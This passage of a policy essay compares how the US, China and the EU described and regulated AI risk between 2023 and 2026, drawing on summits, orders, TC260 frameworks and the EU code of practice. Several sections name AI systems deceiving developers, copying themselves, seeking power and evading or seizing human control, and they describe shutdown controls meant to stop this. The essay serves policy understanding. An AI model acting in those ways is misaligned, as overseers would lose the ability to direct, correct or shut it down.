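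The method made this conclusion almost inevitable. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, and they say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely it is. A search like this can show that some influential people in a country are worried, but not whether they are one percent of its experts or half.

Wasil and Durgin's collection is also weak evidence about governments. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety and security, four come from academics. The other three are from TC260's 2024 requirements, and two of those concern forbidden content. The third, a clause on deception and self-replication, is the only quotation from an official Chinese body on extreme risk, and it dates from after 2023. Of the five American quotations, three are from members of Congress, one is from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one is from Yoshua Bengio, a professor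 in Montreal, testifying to the Senate. None comes from the executive branch, even though Biden's order contained the strongest official American text on the subject. Wasil and Durgin describe the collection as illustrative, and it is best used that way.

### Why the governments differed

Observers have offered four main explanations for the differences between the three positions: political systems, legal powers, distance from the technical frontier, and rivalry. Three governments are too few to separate these explanations properly, but it is still possible to check each one's predictions against what happened.

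Chun and colleagues emphasize political culture, including how much a society trusts central authority compared with a free market. The political system is clearly the best explanation for China's content rules, which predate ChatGPT and have no equivalent in any democracy. The rules also shaped company behavior. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* covers the policies of nine developers, of which only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, prohibited disrupting social order. But the political system doesn't explain why Washington and Brussels, both answerable to voters, wrote such different texts, or why the CAC softened its draft between April and July. Chun and colleagues themselves describe Chinese rule-making as a process in which mid-level officials, academics and companies all have a say, which is quite different from simple central control.

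Legal powers explain more of the differences in how governments described AI risk than is usually recognized. The EU had authority over its market and very little over defense, so it wrote a market law. Biden had to rely on a law about defense supplies, so he framed developers' duties as matters of national defense. Legal powers also explain differences among Chinese agencies, which all worked under the same political system. The CAC, which regulates online content, wrote about content, the science ministry, which oversees research, wrote about autonomous systems, and the diplomats, who regulate nobody, spoke about human control.

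Legal powers don't fully explain these differences, though, because officials also had different priorities in speeches, where they needed no legal authority to mention a risk. Vestager considered discrimination a bigger danger than extinction, and China's UN ambassador devoted much of a speech on AI and peace to complaints about access to technology. Their positions were closer in the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and the European Union all signed.

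Distance from the frontier seems to explain the American and Chinese positions better than the European one. The United States had the most capable models and wrote the most specific text about dangerous capabilities. China's published models were well behind, and its government had reason to see catching up as more urgent than preventing catastrophe. European companies were also behind, yet the EU agreed to the strongest duties on frontier models. A better version of the explanation also considers which companies the duties would affect. Most of the models over the European threshold were American, so the duties fell largely on foreign companies. France and Germany, which had developers of their own trying to catch up, resisted them. On this view, the French, German and Chinese governments all wanted to keep rules on powerful models from holding back companies that had yet to build one.

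Rivalry explains the chip controls and China's repeated protests against them. It may also help explain why none of the three governments limited how powerful a model its own companies could train, although uncertainty about the science is another good reason. It is a poor explanation for why China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, two weeks after the United States tightened its export controls. A government that saw talk of AI safety purely as a way for its rival to stay ahead would not have signed. China may have signed for tactical reasons, but rivalry would then fit a refusal to sign equally well, so it would not help explain the choice.

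The political system is most useful for explaining the positions on social-stability risk, and legal powers are most useful for explaining the form of the rules. The interests of companies trying to catch up are the most plausible explanation for the positions on catastrophic risk, though there is less evidence for it.

### Was China's talk of human control only diplomacy?

In December 2023, there was a good case for doubting China's international statements on AI risk. Chinese diplomats had been calling for human control of AI at the UN since 2021. Over the same two years, Chinese regulators issued detailed rules on recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots, but none required developers to check whether a model could deceive its operators or resist being shut down. Calls for restraint were also convenient for a country that was trying to catch up. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international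 declarations from their sample to capture "authentic domestic policy positions", which suggests that they too saw a difference between what governments say abroad and at home.

One reply to the skeptic was that the Interim Measures could not have reflected the Bletchley Declaration, because the CAC approved them in May and China signed the declaration in November. That is a fair point about the declaration, but it doesn't account for the earlier statements, which officials had two years to act on. Another reply cited Concordia AI's finding that China already had strong regulatory tools it could apply to frontier risks. The finding is evidence that China could regulate those risks, but it doesn't answer the skeptic's question of whether China intended to.

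The claim that there was no domestic effect is too strong. The best evidence against it is that ethics committees had to check whether AI systems were controllable, and that skipping a required review carried penalties. However, nobody had defined "controllable," and the company appointed the committee.

On December 31, 2023, neither the United States nor the EU had a general AI rule in force that required companies to take any step to keep their systems under control. Biden's order described the evasion of human control more clearly than any Chinese text, but its reporting duty had not begun and would not have covered any general-purpose model completed by then. The July commitments on self-replication were voluntary. In the EU, von der Leyen had quoted a warning about extinction, but the AI Act was still a draft, and the final law did not include Parliament's proposed duty of "corrigibility".

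Only China passes a literal reading of the test, and only because of one undefined word. This result reflects the test's flaws more than China's position. A better test is what each government had committed to do next. The United States had a January 2024 deadline and a list of test results it wanted to see. The EU had agreed on duties backed by fines, though companies would have more than a year to prepare. China had a national AI law on its legislative plan, but there was no official draft and no public commitment that the law would cover frontier models.

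The record of 2023 suggests that Chinese officials had done less than their American and European counterparts to turn their words about human control into specific duties, though the gap was smaller than the speeches in Washington and Brussels implied. This doesn't establish whether any of the governments was sincere, since a government can write a good rule for selfish reasons, or sincerely fear something without knowing how to regulate it. American and European officials admitted that methods for testing models were immature.

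## How the positions moved in 2024 and 2025

For most of 2024, officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels continued what they had begun in 2023. The American position changed within days of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. The Chinese and European positions changed more slowly, mainly in technical guidance, which gets less attention than speeches.

### Two UN resolutions and one meeting in Geneva

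On March 21, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, the non-binding *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. American diplomats led the drafting. Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that more than 120 other member states backed the resolution and that it stressed human rights in the design and use of AI. China was a co-sponsor, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

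China led a second non-binding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which passed on July 1 with American support. It is mainly about helping developing countries get and use AI. Neither resolution covers military AI or catastrophic risk, so each government could support the other's text without giving up much.

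The talks that Biden and Xi had promised in November 2023 took place once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) describes an exchange on AI safety and risk management, in which the Americans also raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese side also wanted to discuss American policy. According to the Chinese account quoted by RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, it took "a stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure" in AI.

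The choice of delegates fits this difference. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese account. The two American leaders were technology officials. Beijing apparently treated AI as one part of a difficult relationship with Washington, though it also sent people from the CAC and the science and industry ministries. The meeting produced no agreement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that in August the two governments agreed to meet again "at an appropriate time". They did not hold a second round in 2024 or 2025.

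### Who signed what in Seoul

A week after Geneva, South Korea and Britain hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit. It produced three main texts, all voluntary:

| Text | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, by leaders, May 21 | Joined | Joined | Did not join |
| Ministerial statement, May 22 | Joined | Joined | Did not join |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by 16 companies | Several companies | Mistral | Zhipu AI |

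Ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration published by the AI Seoul Summit (2024). The summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU. The ministers wrote that severe risks could come from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. This wording was far more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control".

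In the third text, companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable, with input from governments. Zhipu's participation shows that a Chinese company could accept such a promise, but it is not evidence of Beijing's official position. The Chinese government gave no public reason for staying out of the ministers' statement. Disagreement about the risks is an unlikely reason, since a Chinese state committee described nearly the same dangers less than four months later.

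### The Party plenum and TC260's first framework

In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets economic policy for years ahead. The resolution it adopted contains hundreds of reforms, and one clause calls for officials to establish a system for overseeing AI *anquan*, which the Party translated as "safety" in its English version.

The context supports that translation better than it did in 2023, when the National Security Commission mentioned AI directly after political security. The plenum's clause appears in a passage on public security, alongside disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. The Party still treated AI as a matter of national security, but it had now grouped AI with hazards that can cause accidental deaths. The resolution binds officials but did not specify what the new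 system should contain.

On September 9, 2024, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is non-binding guidance. It lists 26 risks, half from flaws in the technology itself and half from its use. Earlier Chinese texts had already covered most of them, including bias, data leaks, false content and interference in a country's social order. Two were close to what American and European officials meant by catastrophic risk.

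The first is misuse for weapons and hacking. In the official English version, the wording closely follows the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Executive Order 14110:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | TC260's framework, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Security, national economic security, public health or safety | National security, economic security, public health security |
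| Weapons | Makes it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons | Makes it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" missiles or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| Hacking | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many targets | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" against many targets |

The drafters had very probably read the American text, because the two texts present the same ideas in the same order. The shared phrases alone could have come from a translator. The drafters adopted its focus on how much a model adds to an amateur's abilities, which was a move away from the older Chinese habit of treating dangerous knowledge as forbidden content.

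The second is loss of control. TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". This warning was blunter than anything China had signed, and closer to the October 2023 draft of the Bletchley Declaration than to the final text. The committee listed this risk under ethical risks, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children.

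TC260's remedies were much weaker than its warnings. It recommended keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and tracing how customers use AI systems. For loss of control, its only technical measure was efficient emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. But a system trying to escape its developer would more likely be running in the developer's own data center. Concordia AI likewise found that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for frontier risks.

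TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a threshold, which would have brought China closer to the American and European approach, but it gave no number for the threshold. It listed export restrictions by "certain countries", which an American official would have called a security measure, as a risk to AI *anquan* because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

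### Biden's last texts, and human control of nuclear weapons

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, as his 2023 order had required. It instructed federal agencies but did not bind companies. Most of it was about using AI for defense and intelligence faster than rivals could, and protecting American chips and models from foreign spies. It also made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a system's ability to act autonomously. The Energy Department was to handle classified testing for nuclear risks.

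A companion framework prohibited national security agencies from using AI in certain ways. One rule forbade removing a human from the actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Another forbade using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. These rules partly filled a gap left by Trump's 2020 principles for federal AI, which had exempted defense and intelligence altogether.

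On November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to both governments, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American commission on AI had recommended seeking such a promise in 2021, but the leaders had not announced one when they met in 2023. The statement is not a treaty, and neither government offered a way to verify compliance. It also does not restrict frontier models outside the decision to use nuclear weapons. Still, it was the only specific restraint on AI that the two presidents endorsed together.

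### The American reversal, January to June 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had collected some information from developers in 2024 and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when the revocation removed the instruction behind it. Three days later, Trump signed a new order that set the goal of "global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days.

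The election caused this change. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, which it called dangerous and said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Officials had not found that models were less dangerous than Biden's staff had thought, and they did not publish any assessment of what the reports had cost companies.

Vice President JD Vance explained the new position to other governments on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned about excessive regulation, ideological bias in AI systems, censorship, and authoritarian governments that steal AI or use it for surveillance and propaganda. He also promised that AI would not replace American workers.

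Vance warned that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the company. This worry is reasonable for licensing, which small firms can rarely afford. It applies poorly to the order Trump had just revoked, because the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations affected only companies rich enough to train the largest models.

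The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's final statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counts more than 60 signatories, including China and the EU, and says the text mainly promoted AI development. Because the statement contained very little about catastrophic risk, the American refusal is poor evidence of how Washington saw that risk. The British government complained that the statement did not do enough on national security. The Americans gave no detailed reason, but the statement's emphasis on inclusion, sustainability and international governance conflicted with much of what Vance had said that morning.

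On June 3, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the center would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and look for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden flaws and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. Britain had renamed its own institute in February, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The British change would be hard to see in Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both words.

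### What the July Action Plan kept and dropped

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies and does not bind companies by itself. Its main aim is to win a race against China by removing regulations, building data centers and selling American AI to allies. It also contains the administration's fullest account of the risks of AI.

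| Risk | Place in the 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Kept, with explosives added. CAISI tests frontier models together with their developers, and institutions with federal research money must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers |
| Cyberattacks | Kept. CAISI tests for them, and companies and agencies share warnings |
| Foreign models | Expanded. CAISI looks for backdoors, censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models |
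| A rival's access to chips | Kept. Agencies explore ways to verify where chips are and tighten controls on parts for chipmaking machines |
| Harm to workers | Changed. Agencies study job losses and pay for retraining, with nothing on surveillance at work or collective bargaining |
| Discrimination | Dropped as a harm to address |
| Misinformation | Dropped, apart from measures against fake evidence in court |
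| Evasion of human control | Dropped as a named danger. Research on controlling AI systems continues |

The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. In 2023, the framework had listed discrimination and damage to the natural environment among the harms to consider. The administration replaced the earlier concern about bias against groups with one about political bias. An order Trump signed the same day required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An American government had now begun to judge what chatbots say about politics, but the order was much weaker than China's content rules because companies could still sell other models to everyone else.

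The last row of the table needs qualification. The plan acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how their most advanced systems work, and it proposed research on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. A researcher worried about loss of control would want much of the same work, but the White House justified it on defense grounds, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in that field. The plan does not mention models deceiving their developers, a danger that Biden's order had included in a legal definition.

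CAISI's report on the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on September 30, showed the new priorities. It found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models, and that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives more often. The first finding concerns safety in the 2023 sense, but the Commerce Department presented it as a reason not to rely on a rival's product.

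The administration's actions did not always match its description of the rivalry. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then agreed in July to allow them again, a week before the plan called for tighter export controls.

### China's leaders and a new association

Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-man committee at the top of the Communist Party, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos the day after Trump revoked Biden's order. He called unrestrained international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. According to Concordia AI, he also compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence without them. Chinese leaders rarely use the term "gray rhino" for specific risks, and its use about financial risks has sometimes preceded real measures. The speech also suited China's efforts to loosen American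 export controls, as did its diplomats' earlier calls for restraint.

Domestic texts from the following month are better evidence that officials were taking the subject seriously. The revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 25 lists AI *anquan*, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies, among the things authorities should monitor. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session that put AI under public security, as the plenum had. Neither described a specific danger from frontier models.

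At the Paris summit, eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association. They described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and claimed government backing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that an official of China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed that support in July. The association gave foreign institutes a contact in China, but it was a network of existing bodies with no published mandate to test companies' models.

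The July confirmation came at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which released a Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan. Its 13 proposals include shared platforms for safety tests whose results several countries would recognize, information sharing about threats, emergency responses, more safety research, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a world AI cooperation organization, probably based in Shanghai. Concordia AI cautions that the conference issued the plan, not the central government directly, and that the plan named no body to carry it out.

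American and Chinese officials openly disagreed about international AI governance at the UN Security Council on September 24. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saying that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, asked for AI to stay under human control and for major powers to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. Trump still supported one international measure that week, telling the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

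### TC260's framework, version 2.0

The revised framework, produced at the CAC's direction, appeared on September 15, 2025. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Jiang (2025) reports that the preface attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation". These included models that reason step by step, and small, capable models whose weights anyone can download. Like version 1.0, the revision is not binding.

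| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future risk, in one sentence under ethics | Also a governing principle, with sudden leaps in intelligence as a possible cause |
| Measures against it | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Weapons misuse | AI reduces the skill that amateurs need | Training data contains weapons knowledge, and search tools can add more |
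| Measures against it | Exclude sensitive training data, trace end use | Retains the exclusion of sensitive training data |
| Published model weights | Flaws can spread to models that others build | Criminals can also train "malicious models" more easily |
| Grading | Proposed, without levels | Five levels, from low to extremely serious |

The larger change was on loss of control. In 2024, TC260 described the danger vividly but proposed almost no measures against it. In 2025, it added a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix saying that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260's circuit breakers and single-step shutdown as countermeasures. These measures, like the stop buttons in texts from before 2023, may not work on the power-seeking systems that TC260 described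 in both years.

Version 2.0 explains the weapons problem but only partly solves it. TC260 recognized that a model learns about pathogens and explosives from the same broad data that makes it useful. Excluding the most sensitive data can help, but a model can still piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking facts or find the missing information online.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. This would be a real change if regulators adopted it, because the binding rules of 2023 depended on whether a service could influence the public. Within ten days, TC260 began recruiting organizations to draft a grading standard.

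Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience was domestic, because it was released at a Chinese cybersecurity event and version 1.0 had already led to work on domestic standards. However, both versions came with an official English translation, and TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer also think control of political content remained the main purpose of China's binding rules.

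Other Chinese texts from that autumn support their caution. A week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies that do not mention loss of control. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in October added an article on AI but no new duties for developers. In November, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely to occur soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In 2023, Vestager had given much the same reason for putting discrimination ahead of extinction. The national AI law that could have made the guidance binding was no closer, since in 2025 the legislature promised only more research on it.

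### The EU names four risks, then proposes a delay

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties began in stages. The prohibitions applied from February 2, 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2025, though the Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026.

Developers needed to know what "systemic risk" meant in practice, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's chapter on that subject, explains that signing is voluntary. The Act's duties bind companies whether they sign or not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

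That chapter requires developers of models with systemic risk to look for risks in two ways. They follow a set procedure to identify risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They must also always examine four named risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists:

- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behavior by deceptive or similar means on a large scale

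Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept, tests the model against that level, and sends the AI Office a report before release. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among its possible sources. The AI Act had mentioned control only in a recital that repeated the words of the Bletchley Declaration.

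Discrimination is not on the list. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but later drafts made it something for companies to consider, and members of Parliament protested. A developer may still identify it as a systemic risk through the general procedure. The drafters' reason was defensible: biased decisions usually come from a particular use of a model, which other parts of the Act cover, while the ability to help design a weapon is a property of the model itself. But this reasoning depended on those other parts taking effect.

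On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws that would postpone the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. The rules could start earlier if the necessary technical standards were ready. The package would also reduce paperwork for medium-sized companies, drop some registration duties and give the AI Office more supervision of systems built on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council had not yet accepted the proposal at the end of 2025.

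The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the bodies writing the standards were late, so companies would not have known how to comply. Political pressure had also grown. Von der Leyen had promised in Paris to cut red tape, dozens of European companies asked for a pause in July, and the Trump administration attacked EU technology rules throughout the year. The delay did not apply to the duties on frontier models, so if it passed, developers of those models would have to work on loss of control more than two years before banks had to check their credit models for bias.

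### Which differences narrowed and which reversed

| Difference at the end of 2023 | Position at the end of 2025 | Main event behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| China's domestic texts ignored help with CBRN weapons | Narrowed. All three governments' texts name it | TC260's first framework, September 2024 |
| The American order described loss of control most clearly | Reversed. Chinese guidance and the EU code describe it, and the American plan does not | Trump's revocation, January 2025 |
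| EU officials put discrimination ahead of extreme risks | Reversed for frontier models | The EU code, July 2025 |
| Washington and Brussels both wanted to reduce discrimination by AI | Widened, though the EU may delay some of its rules | The revocation and the American plan |
| The United States led work on frontier safety with allies, and China complained of exclusion | Partly reversed. Washington rejected global governance, and Beijing proposed a new organization | The change of administration, first visible in Paris |
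| Only China judged the political content of chatbots | Narrowed slightly | The American plan and procurement order, July 2025 |

Positions on security changed less than those on the other three kinds of risk. Biden's memorandum and Trump's plan both treated China as the main rival and frontier models as a possible source of weapons, and China continued to object to export controls. In December 2025, only the EU had legally binding duties on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and it could not yet impose fines for breaching them.

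Events in 2024 and 2025 fit poorly with one explanation for the differences in 2023, that governments worry more about catastrophic risk when their companies are close to the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 model brought China much closer in January 2025, and TC260 strengthened its passages on loss of control that September, but it had first warned about AI seizing control four months before R1. The United States removed the same danger from its official policy while its companies still led. The 2024 election explains the American change far better, so the position could change again without any new discovery about AI.

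## The positions in 2026: cyber-capable models and talks between Washington and Beijing

The American position changed again in 2026, mainly because of a new model. In early April, the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, which was unusually good at breaking into computers. It could work out how to exploit flaws in software, which greatly shortens the time needed to prepare an attack, and Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of such flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic released it only to a limited group. Who had access mattered a great deal, because defenders can use such a model to repair flaws before anyone attacks, and attackers can use it to find them first.

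JD Vance told other governments in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He later warned the heads of AI companies on a call that attackers with cyber-capable models could cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants faster than local governments could respond, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. The Week's *AI* puts Mythos first among three causes of the White House's change of policy. The American Enterprise Institute's essay *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes the remark "No one cared about AI until Mythos." That is an exaggeration, since Biden's staff had included automated hacking in a legal definition in a 2023 order. But Trump had revoked that order, and his officials now had to write a new one.

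### The order Trump postponed

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, telephoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review of new models could turn into a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. Trump then told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

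Other people close to Trump wanted the order, or something stronger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a group in the White House that took the risks of frontier models seriously. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory tests.

Trump signed a revised version on June 2. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable differences from the May draft. The government would get up to 30 days with a model before its developer gave it to other partners. The draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the system's drafters had to consult.

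### How the June order works

Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds federal agencies and asks companies to cooperate. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the following system:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark, a secret test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
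2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

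The 30 days in the fourth step come before a model's release to trusted partners, who may then have the model to themselves for an indefinite period. News reports often described the step as a 30-day review before public release, which Just Security points out is a mistake. During the period of exclusive access, a hospital chosen as a partner could repair its systems, while a hospital left out would have to wait.

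Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval for new models. Most of the rest of the order is about the government's own defenses. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Those are almost the same institutions Vance had warned about. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

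| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that bring a model under the order | CBRN weapons, hacking, evasion of human control | Hacking |
| How officials identify the models | A published definition, with training compute as a stand-in | A classified test, with the NSA setting the threshold |
| What developers do | Must report their plans, their security and the results of any tests | May let the government use the model |
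| When | During training and afterwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Legal basis for duties on companies | Defense Production Act | None needed, because taking part is voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, and a clause rules out licensing |
| Discrimination, privacy and workers | Tasks for federal agencies | Nothing |

The 2026 order is better designed in one respect. A benchmark measures the dangerous ability directly, while training compute was only an indirect sign of it, and officials with access to the model don't have to rely on a company's summary of its own tests.

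It is also much narrower. A model that helped amateurs make pathogens, or one that deceived its developers, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. Officials could look for some of those dangers under agreements the Commerce Department had signed earlier in 2026 to test frontier models through CAISI, but those agreements were voluntary too. The benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly, although the order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers.

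Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft but acknowledged its drawbacks. Companies that took part would release models later than those that didn't, and CAISI might not have enough staff, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials who help choose trusted partners can also favor some firms. They thought these drawbacks were worth accepting because without a settled procedure the government would still get involved, through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. The shorter period in the signed version reduces the delay but probably makes the staffing problem worse.

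### Who may use the strongest models

Their prediction about case-by-case intervention held up well. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration had already acted on April 30 to block an expansion of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos. In the week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The government then banned foreigners from using it, a step Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". AEI dates the Commerce Department's export control to June 12, ten days after Trump signed a text ruling out mandatory licensing, and describes the result as "an ad hoc licensing regime". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* also criticizes wild swings and calls for more stable regulation.

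The two policies conflict less than they appear to. Section 3(c) only bars reading that section as a license requirement, and export controls rest on separate laws. They also follow the reasoning behind the chip controls, that a powerful technology is a threat mainly when the wrong people have it. The order lets an American company decide whether to show its model to the government, while the export control would bar it from selling that model to a customer in Paris.

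Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected Mythos was American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed to them. On this account, China had a practical reason to want rules on cyberattacks because of a model it did not have.

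### Xi on loss of control, July 17

Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on July 17, 2026. The speech has no legal force. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Near the end, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

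Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls that last phrase Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had used the term at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

Most of the speech was about growth and access. Xi encouraged open-source AI and put China's core "smart economy" industries at one trillion yuan or more, about the target that the State Council's 2017 plan had set for the core AI industry in 2030. He objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that Chinese diplomats had made about American policy since 2021. He also compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop both fast and steadily. China's ambassador had used the image of a runaway horse at the UN in 2023.

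The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) summarizes the speech at length. It mentions human control and the "inherent and secondary" risks but omits the sentence on loss of control. The ministry's 2023 summary of the Global AI Governance Initiative left out a sentence too, the one on human control. The ministry may have cut the 2026 sentence only to shorten the speech, but it kept the number of countries that would get a Chinese weather-warning system.

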